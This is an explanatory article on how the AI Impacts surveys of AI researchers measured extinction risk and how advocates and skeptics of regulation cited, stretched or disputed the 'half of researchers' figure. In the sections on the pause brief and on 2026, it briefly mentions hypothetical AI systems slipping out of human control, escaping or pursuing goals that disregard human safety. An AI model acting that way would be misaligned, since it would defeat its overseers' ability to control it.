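# How advocates and skeptics of AI regulation cite surveys of AI researchers

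## What the 2022 survey asked and what "half of researchers" refers to

Since 2023, people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence have often cited the survey result that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim comes from the 2022 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had recently published papers in the field. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a widely repeated version of the claim in a talk, saying that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". BroBible covered the talk in *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*.

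The claim matters to arguments over AI law because lawmakers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the danger, so they have to rely on somebody's judgment. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it carefully already depends on guesses about benefits and harms, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to decide. She adds that the answers refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about it. Some critics argue, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from regulating the harms AI does today, such as discrimination. Others dispute the number itself, including the writer Mathias Sundin, who calls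 the claim untrue in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*.

### How AI Impacts ran the survey

AI Impacts drew its 2022 sample from people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It randomly divided these researchers between its own survey and another team's, looked for email addresses, and wrote to about 4,271 people. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 of them (17%) responded, some only in part, between June 12 and August 3, before ChatGPT was released. The invitation described the topic broadly and did not mention risk. Most of those invited could expect payment, which was $50 in the final round.

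No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. AI Impacts wanted the survey to take about 15 minutes, so it gave each person a random subset of the questions. People who had taken an earlier survey instead received the questions they had answered before, so that their views could be compared over time. Random assignment keeps the smaller group answering each question representative of all respondents, but it makes the results less precise. Each risk figure is therefore based on fewer people than the survey's 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, gives the actual counts. It also reports that more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it, although 27% of the 2022 respondents left before the end. Low counts are therefore due far more to assignment and early exits than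 to people skipping questions. Whether the people who never replied to the survey hold different views is a separate dispute.

Most of the headline results are medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest, so a median of 5% means at least half the respondents answered 5% or more, and at least half answered 5% or less. It does not mean that 5% of researchers expect a disaster, a misreading that Grace warned against in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

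### Three questions about very bad outcomes

Three questions in the 2022 survey are relevant to the claim. They differ in what respondents had to assume, which outcome they had to judge, and what would cause that outcome.

The **impact question** depends on the idea of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what firms would adopt. It then asked them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good", with rapidly growing human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

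The 559 people who answered gave the worst outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14%. A quarter of them gave it no chance, 48% gave it at least 10%, and the remaining 27% or so fell in between. The mean is almost three times the median because a small group was much more pessimistic than the rest. In 2022, 9% of respondents thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not, up from 3% in 2016. The slogan also omits the two good outcomes, to which respondents assigned an average of 50% of their probability, compared with 31% for the two bad ones.

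The question assumes that HLMI will exist. Someone who doubts that it ever will can therefore give the worst outcome a 10% probability and still think the overall danger from AI is much smaller than 10%.

The words "e.g. human extinction" leave open what else a respondent might count as extremely bad, so AI Impacts added two questions in 2022. One was about the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Respondents did not have to assume HLMI, and there was no deadline. The median of the 149 answers was 5%.

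In the other new question, AI Impacts asked about the same outcome from a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer among the 162 people who responded was 10%. AI Impacts gave each person in the relevant subset either this question or the catastrophe question, so the two medians come from different people.

### Two sources for "half"

The "half of researchers" claim can rest on either of two results. The first is the 48% from the impact question, which Grace herself described as "nearly half". With 559 answers, the sampling error is about four percentage points in each direction, so rounding 48% up to half is a small exaggeration. The second is the median of 10% from the control question, which means that at least half of the people who answered gave 10% or more. Harris's version, which refers to "our inability to control AI", follows the control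 question almost word for word. That question had 162 answers, so its sampling error is about twice as large.

The catastrophe question comes closest to the usual short form of the claim, that AI has a given chance of causing extinction, but its results do not support the "half of researchers" slogan. The median answer was 5%, so at least half of respondents gave 5% or less, and a majority cannot have given 10% or more.

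None of the three questions is about extinction alone. The impact question includes extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The other two pair it with permanent and severe disempowerment, which would seem to include a future in which people survive but no longer have any real say over what happens to them. In March 2023 Grace guessed that much of the "extremely bad" probability referred to disasters on the scale of extinction, because the new questions had produced similar numbers. She is more guarded in the later AI Impacts FAQ, where she writes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents placed on literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, because several people wrote in other risks and AI researchers often seem more concerned about problems other than extinction. She accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

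This concession should settle the wording, because it comes from the person with the most reason to defend the survey. A defensible version of the claim is that about half of the researchers who answered ESPAI 2022 gave at least a 10% chance to AI leading to extinction or something comparably bad. That is still a striking result, but it describes only those who responded, and it includes outcomes other than extinction.

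### Why the control question should not have the higher median

The medians of the two new questions are in the wrong order. Whenever human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment, advances in AI have caused it too. The catastrophe question also covers other routes to the same end, for instance a group of people who keep full control of a powerful system and use it to destroy or subjugate everyone else. Loss of control is one part of the larger category, and a part cannot be more probable than the whole:

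P(catastrophe through loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances)

Yet the median was 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the broader one.

AI Impacts offers two explanations. The first is noise. Different people answered the two questions, so no one need have contradicted themselves, and one group may by chance have contained more worried people. The second is the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it matches a familiar picture. Humans losing control of their machines is a familiar story, so adding that detail makes the scenario easier to picture than "AI advances" alone, even though each added condition can only make it less probable.

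The 2023 survey, which put both questions to far more people, helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. The order was wrong again, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4% for the control question, against 5% and 16.2% for the catastrophe question. A second reversal in the same direction makes chance a less likely explanation, though it does not rule it out. The gap is also smaller than a doubling of the median suggests. In 2023, 51% of those who answered the control question gave at least 10%, compared with 47% for the catastrophe question. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a difference of a few percentage points in the share giving at least 10% can move the median from 5% to 10%. Whether "half" of researchers give at least 10% may therefore depend on a few words in the question.

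### The 2023 results and the missing 2024 ones

For the next round, in October 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Everyone who completed the survey received the impact question and one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. One of the three was new and repeated the catastrophe question with a time limit, "within the next 100 years".

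| Question | 2022: answers | 2022: median | 2022: gave at least 10% | 2023: answers | 2023: median | 2023: mean | 2023: gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ("extremely bad" outcome of HLMI) | 559 | 5% | 48% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Catastrophe (from AI advances) | 149 | 5% | no more than half | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control (from human inability to control AI) | 162 | 10% | at least half | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
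| Catastrophe within 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Depending on the question, then, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. (In one passage Grace and colleagues write "greater than" 10%, but their abstract has "at least", and only that reading fits the numbers: if 51% had answered more than 10% to the control question, its median would lie above 10%.)

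The medians were the same in 2022 and 2023, and the larger 2023 sample makes them much harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few dozen people. But on the better-known impact question, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, its 2016 level. The 2022 survey, the source of the slogan, was the most pessimistic of the three on this measure. The wider choice of venues does not appear to explain the drop, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample. Of the two sources for "half", only the control question still supported it in 2023, by one percentage point.

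A more reliable figure for concern among researchers comes from the 2023 survey, in which 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Even among the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ, written after the journal article came out, still listed the results as "coming soon". Researchers have continued to use the 2023 figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event, uses the catastrophe question's median of 5% and mean of 16.2% as its benchmark for expert opinion. The audience's mean before the event was 50.5%, but these people had chosen to attend and answered a slightly altered version of the question.

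## Where the figure was cited in the case for and against regulation

Grace (2022) posted a summary of the results on August 4, 2022, the day after the survey closed. According to Sundin, the "half of researchers" claim began to spread at the end of that year. In the spring of 2023, campaigners for slower AI development cited it in newspaper essays and a policy brief. Citations are much harder to find in testimony to Congress and in the documents behind state AI bills, where advocates and opponents have mostly appealed to prominent scientists, open letters and public polls.

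### The pause letter and its companion brief

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best-known appeal of that spring, cites no survey of researchers in its text or references. In this open letter, dated March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. The institute listed twelve books and papers, among them Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, to support the statement that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". It cited press coverage of the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind to show that the labs acknowledge the risks.

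The confusion may have arisen because four people who signed the letter also used the survey elsewhere that spring: Tristan Harris, his colleague Aza Raskin, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the institute's president, Max Tegmark. The letter also links to the Future of Life Institute's policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), dated April 12, which do mention the survey.

The figure appears in footnote 3, in the introduction, which is attached to a sentence warning that AI systems could pursue goals that place negligible value on human safety or even human existence. According to the institute, almost half of the "over 700 leading AI experts" who took part put the probability that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run at 10% or more, which is the 48% from the impact question. But the institute then described this outcome as "causing human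 extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", quoting different questions, on catastrophe and control, that far fewer people answered. The footnote also omits the assumption that HLMI will exist, and it gives the size of the whole survey rather than the 559 people who answered the impact question.

The splice probably did not inflate the number by much, since 47% of the 2023 respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the catastrophe question. The institute also kept both "nearly" and "at least", unlike the other 2023 versions discussed below.

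The recommendations begin on the next page. The institute wanted outside auditors to certify high-risk systems before deployment, governments to require a risk assessment for access to large amounts of computing power, and the law to hold developers of general-purpose AI strictly liable for harm, even without proof of negligence. It justified audits by the unexpected capabilities of general-purpose models, compute controls by the fact that computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and liability by the need to make carelessness expensive. It used the survey only to establish that the danger is serious, not to argue for any of these measures. For the recommendations as a whole, it claimed "a broader consensus among AI policy experts" without giving a source, and those experts are a different group from the machine-learning researchers in the survey.

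### An airplane, an asteroid and a press sheet

Two days after the date on the pause letter, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) illustrated the claim with an analogy in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. They asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10 percent chance that it will crash and kill everyone on it. They wrote that technology companies are racing to put all of humanity on that plane.

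Their description of the survey itself was closer to the original than their comparison was. They kept "10 percent or greater" and mentioned disempowerment in parentheses. But they wrongly described the respondents as "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts had chosen them for their conference papers, regardless of seniority or employer. They also gave the cause as "future A.I. systems" in general, which most closely matches the catastrophe question, which had a median answer of 5%.

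The comparison fairly shows that passengers can have reason to stay off a plane even if they don't think a crash is likely. Harari and his co-authors used it to argue that AI companies, like drug companies, should not release products before rigorous safety checks. It is weaker as a description of the evidence, because aircraft engineers have examined the plane and can draw on a long record of flights and crashes, while the researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built. The story also refers to half of everyone who worked on the plane, whereas the survey figure refers to half of the researchers who replied.

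In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published by TIME on April 25, Tegmark (2023) compared AI to an asteroid instead of an airplane. If half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, he wrote, one might expect humanity to rush to deflect it. He attributed the same estimate about AI first to "half of AI researchers" and later to "half of all AI researchers". Adding "all" applies a result about survey respondents to the whole field. Both times he kept "at least" but named only extinction as the outcome.

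Astronomers, too, have better evidence than AI researchers, since they can calculate an asteroid's path from measurements. An asteroid also brings no benefits, so deciding to deflect it is easy. Tegmark anticipated this objection and granted that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could have huge benefits, but only if its goals match ours. He argued that nobody yet has a trustworthy plan for ensuring that.

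In September, the Future of Life Institute cited the number again in a press sheet, *AI Answers Now* (2023). The sheet describes the cause and outcome much as the control question does, but it omits "at least" and reports that half of AI experts "think" there is "a 10% chance". The omission makes the respondents look less worried than they were, because the half includes everyone who answered 20%, 50% or more.

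| Version | Who is counted | Outcome | Cause | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harari and colleagues, March 2023 | half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | extinction or similar disempowerment | future AI systems | 10% or greater |
| Future of Life Institute, brief, April 2023 | nearly half of respondents among "over 700 leading AI experts" | "extremely bad", glossed as extinction or similar disempowerment | advanced AI | at least 10% |
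| Tegmark, April 2023 | half of (all) AI researchers | extinction | AI | at least 10% |
| Future of Life Institute, press sheet, September 2023 | half of AI experts | extinction or similar disempowerment | human inability to control AI | 10% |

The press sheet also cites a Stanford report's figure that 36% of researchers believe AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". On regulation, though, the institute cited the public's views, reporting that 55% of Americans favored a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and that 69% supported a six-month pause in AI development.

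### The fact-checks of 2023

Sundin published his rebuttal on May 9, two weeks after Tegmark's essay. He called the claim a factoid, meaning "an invented or assumed statement presented as a fact". The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge recommended the article the next day. Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, checked the claim in a blog post the same year and was not convinced by the survey. Critics often object that only about 4% of the researchers invited had answered the control question, though that figure depends partly on how AI Impacts assigned its questions.

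Sundin also reframed the data to write an optimistic headline. The results allow one, since just over half of those who answered the impact question gave the worst outcome less than a 10% chance. A headline based on that majority would be as accurate as the slogan, but less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the same people still gave a catastrophe a chance of several percent.

Critics also paraphrased the claim inaccurately. Sundin summed it up as "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", which is much easier to refute than what Tegmark or Harari had written. Both had reported a probability of 10% or more, and someone who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks humanity will probably survive.

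In his essay, Tegmark wrote that "superintelligence denial" is common even among experts on AI and AI safety. He attributed it partly to industry funding and partly to cognitive biases, such as the difficulty of foreseeing exponential change. This explanation is hard to reconcile with his use of the survey, because a skeptic can ask why anyone should trust researchers when they confirm the danger if bias makes them unreliable when they dismiss it. Tegmark could answer that people whose income depends on AI have a financial reason to play down its dangers, so their warnings deserve more weight than their reassurances.

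AI Impacts now uses the lower median, 5%, to summarize the results in its FAQ. An advocate who cited that figure would give up the round "half" and "10%", but the claim would no longer depend on the wording of the control question.

### Testimony to the US Senate

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of AI Insight Forums, for which invited experts submitted written statements. In four of these statements, three by people who warned of extinction and one by a skeptic, the only quotation from a survey of researchers is in the skeptic's statement.

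Six months after citing ESPAI 2022 in TIME, Tegmark left it out of his statement for the October 24 forum, *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023). He instead cited the more than 30,000 people who had signed the pause letter, and a one-sentence statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories of the one-sentence statement included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and more than 350 other executives, researchers and engineers. Based on such warnings, Tegmark asked Congress to require independent audits and licenses before companies deploy highly capable systems, and to refuse licenses for systems that nobody can control.

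The computer scientist Stuart Russell relied on the same sentence at the forum of December 6. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, added that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought human-level AI was much closer than they had previously estimated. This informal poll is evidence about timing, not about extinction. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to control smarter-than-human AI, also cited researchers on timing. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, wrote of "a growing number of AI researchers" who expect human-level AI within a decade, but gave no figure. His claim that extinction is the most likely result of building such systems too early rested on his own institute's assessment.

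These sources have some advantages over a survey. A senator can look up who signed a statement and call them to testify, and a chief executive's warning about his own industry's product is notable. But a list of signatures doesn't record how many people were asked to sign, so it cannot show what share of the field agrees, which AI Impacts set out to estimate.

The skeptic was Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. In her statement for the December forum, Omaar (2023) compared fears about "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She still argued that lawmakers should not ignore the risk. Some experts warn of it and others dismiss it, and because lawmakers cannot know who is right, she wrote, they should first try to understand how the harm would come about. She supported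 this with a quotation from a 2020 survey on existential risk scenarios, that it was "no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible". That remark describes the state of the debate and does not report survey answers, but it points to information missing from the "half of researchers" claim. Two people can both answer 10% while one imagines an engineered pandemic and the other a machine that resists shutdown, and a regulator needs to know which scenario they mean to decide what auditors should test.

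Omaar proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would watch for signs of human-level AI and raise the alarm. Companies could take part voluntarily.

### State bills in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety protocols, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), which legislators received before a hearing on June 18, opens with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. The committee's staff repeated the letter's phrase about loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction" when describing what the bill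 was meant to prevent.

Supporters also relied on the reputations of individual researchers. When the bill passed the Assembly that August, Senator Wiener's office announced that the "top two most cited AI researchers of all time", Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, backed it. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, began its account of the dispute with the pause letter of March 2023. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled the public rather than researchers, and found that 59% of respondents supported the bill and 20% opposed it after reading arguments from both sides.

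Opponents also had support from researchers. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, cited a commentary against the bill by a "renowned computer scientist" and a letter from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Since both sides could cite eminent scientists, a representative survey of the field might have helped. The survey in the opponents' economic analysis, however, was a McKinsey poll of businesses, which Encina Advisors (2024) used to show that 72% of organizations had adopted AI.

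Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to rules without an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a standard that a survey of opinion would not have met. Legislative staff drew on different material for SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill of the following year. *SB 53* (2025), the July 16 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Bengio, and the findings of a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto. The committee's September analysis refers to harms that "many experts have warned of" but gives no number.

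SB 1047 and SB 53 also covered harms far smaller than the human extinction that the surveys asked about, so a legislator who thinks extinction impossible could still vote for either bill. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage, and the July version of SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

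New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course in 2025. When the state Senate passed it in June, its Senate sponsor, Gounardes (2025), asked in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags. In July, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, cited a warning by OpenAI's Sam Altman about AI and biological threats, and appealed more generally to "the people who know AI best". One opponent, the AI Alliance (2025), speaking for open-source developers and academics, argued that the bill would damage New York's standing as a center of AI innovation. The act is now law, and according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, it requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans and creates a state office to enforce this.

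### September 2026 and researchers' own estimates

In September 2026 the 10% figure came up again in public debate, this time as the opinion of individual researchers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Common Dreams reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low. It also quoted Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, saying that "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

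In a statement that year, Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to the Kashmir Reader, and by September he had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Axios also updated the airplane comparison, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The new version drew its force from one engineer's position rather than from the number of engineers who were worried, as in 2023.

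Hubinger's estimate is considerably more pessimistic than the typical survey answer. He was speaking of extinction alone, and within ten years. The nearest question in ESPAI 2023 allowed a hundred years and included permanent disempowerment, so anyone's answer to it should be at least as high:

P(extinction within 10 years) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment within 100 years)

The median answer to that broader question was 5%, and 41% of respondents gave at least 10%. Hubinger's estimate is also at least 10%, but one estimate cannot show whether that group has grown since. Turner knows the field, but "many researchers" is not a count. The figures in circulation also don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

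The individual estimates are more recent. The respondents of 2023 had not seen the systems of 2026, while Hubinger works at a company that builds them. But his employer, Anthropic, was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and some critics dismissed his post as fear marketing. That motive is hard to attribute to a survey respondent whose answer is reported only as part of a median. Politicians can, however, question a named expert. At an event that Sanders held at the Capitol in 2026, the Chinese AI scientist Zeng Yi, who had signed the pause letter three years earlier, was pressed on whether uncontrolled AI could escape with calamitous results. He said it could, because there is no "scientific evidence of how to secure ourselves", according to the transcript published by Pekingnology.

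## Whether the sample and the wording support the claim

Critics who say that only 4% of researchers answered the question behind the slogan get the figure by simple division. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people in 2022, and 162 of them answered the control question, the one with the 10% median:

162 / 4,271 ≈ 3.8%

The arithmetic is right, but the result is misleading as a response rate because it counts people who never saw the question as people who declined to answer it. AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, and Grace and colleagues report that more than 90% of those who saw a given question answered it. Since 162 people answered the control question, at most 180 can have seen it (162 / 0.9), so at least 558 of the 738 respondents never had the chance to answer.

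The small number of answers leaves a sampling error of about eight percentage points in each direction, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true share between about 42% and 58%.

People who quit partway through are a bigger problem for the 2022 survey than for the 2023 one. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished. Grace calculates that even if the least worried 5% had quit early, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still have been 5%. In 2022, only 73% finished. The impact question had 559 answers, so 179 respondents did not answer it. If all 179 would have given the worst outcome less than a 10% chance, the share giving it at least 10% would fall from 48% to 36%. That is a worst case, since people abandon questionnaires for many reasons unrelated to their opinions.

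### What the people who did not reply might think

The larger gap is the 83% of invited researchers who did not respond. A response rate of 17% is not unusual for a survey of specialists. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which surveys sent to more people tended to have lower rates. A 2025 survey of AI researchers led from University College London had a response rate of 4%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who don't respond would have answered differently from those who do.

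The survey shows very little about everyone invited without an assumption about the people who didn't respond. Of the 17% who responded, 48% gave at least a 10% chance on the impact question, which is about 8% of all those invited. The true share could be anywhere from about 8%, if nobody else shared their view, to about 91%, if everybody else did.

A more useful approach is to suppose that people who would give at least 10% were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. The true share among those invited is then

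(0.48 / *k*) / (0.48 / *k* + 0.52)

| *k* | True share giving at least 10% | Response rate in that group | Response rate among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (worried people less likely to respond) | 58% | 14% | 21% |
| 1 (no bias) | 48% | 17% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 22% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 26% | 13% |
| 3 | 24% | 35% | 12% |

Nobody has measured *k*, but AI Impacts has measured similar ratios for characteristics it could look up. For the 2023 survey, it compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps amount to ratios of roughly 1.2 to 1.6, so a *k* of 1.5 would be about as large as the biggest differences AI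 Impacts found. A *k* of 3 would require worried researchers to respond at three times the rate of their colleagues, even though the invitation did not mention risk. A true share near 40% is therefore more plausible than one near 25%, though response gaps between demographic groups are only a rough guide to gaps between people with different opinions.

Even a small response bias could make the word "half" wrong. On the impact question the share was already below half, and the 51% on the 2023 control question would drop below half if worried researchers were 5% more likely to respond than others. It would take a larger bias to lower the 5% median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so those researchers would have to be about 1.4 times as likely to respond as others before that share fell below half.

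### Grace's defense of the sample

Grace argues in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ that self-selection, in which people choose to answer because of their views, cannot have produced the main result. She does not estimate *k*. Most of her figures come from ESPAI 2023, not the 2022 survey behind the slogan, though AI Impacts ran the two in much the same way.

The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts sent a notice beforehand and at least four reminders, and it tested payment on two small groups. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Payment helps because it attracts people with no particular interest in the subject. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned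 extinction. Grace reasons that if the subject put off many unworried researchers, more of them would have quit when they reached it, yet nearly everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it. That argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which more than a quarter of those who started did not finish.

Some recipients may have recognized the people behind the survey. A reader of *2022 ai expert survey results*, an announcement on a forum for effective altruists, asked whether the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had caused self-selection. The reply was that the team probably had no data on selection bias and that there was no obvious way to measure it. In the FAQ, Grace reports that she tried several combinations of logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic difference in response rates, although she says this was not a careful experiment. Similar response rates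 would not rule out self-selection, because a logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of unworried ones.

Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023 only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which was described as having a particular interest in the subject. Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety. If all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the share giving at least 10% on the impact question from 38% to 31%. Grace also found that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as all respondents.

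This is a good defense of the 5% median, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote it. It supports the slogan much less, because with a median of 5%, a majority of this group cannot have given 10% or more. Among people who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal", the median was 9%.

Some skeptics also chose not to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the 2023 questions. His absence would push the results toward more worry, as would the enthusiasm of safety researchers, a few of whom wrote to AI Impacts to check that their colleagues had been invited. In 2024 Grace asked people who declined to give their reasons. Only 12 replied, and two of them said they feared consequences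 of such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. She thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. If 10% did in 2022, and all of them would have answered below 10% while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 48% would become 44%.

Other gaps in the sample bias the extinction estimates downward instead. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, but those who did gave a higher median answer to the extinction questions, at 10%.

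### Which researchers AI Impacts invited, and who paid

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey because she does not usually answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspects that busy senior people did the same, leaving a sample of junior researchers and people keen to be heard. Highly cited researchers did respond less often, but the views of those who did respond were much like everyone else's. In 2023, 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Experience made more of a difference, with the share falling to 48% among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current field.

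Mitchell also objects to the choice of conferences. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six but still left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers, but this doesn't address her objection, since none of the six venues specializes in ethics. The survey represents people who publish at large technical venues. Whether they are the right experts depends on the question, because knowing how to train a model is different from knowing how societies cope with a dangerous technology.

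The objection about money concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research in the journal article, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism, told Scientific American that more and more people are having second thoughts about letting the movement set the agenda for AI regulation.

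Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. Much of the money goes to respondents, and she writes that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to create bias. She also told Scientific American that her colleagues disagree about AI more than people think, and that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. Her team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymized data, so critics can check for manipulation. These points don't rule out a subtler influence, in which people who already consider extinction important choose to ask about it.

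### What the questions take for granted

Dietterich mainly objects that many questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

The first point is fair about the impact question, but the extinction questions do not include that assumption, and their medians were at least as high. The second goes too far. A quarter of respondents to the 2022 impact question gave the worst outcome a 0% chance, and if most had done so, the slogan would have had no basis. Another team, Zhang and colleagues, put a similar question to authors from the same two conferences in 2019 and got a median of only 2%. The survey also covered risks other than extinction. In 2023, half of the respondents considered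 everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction, and 86% of those who rated the spread of false information said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

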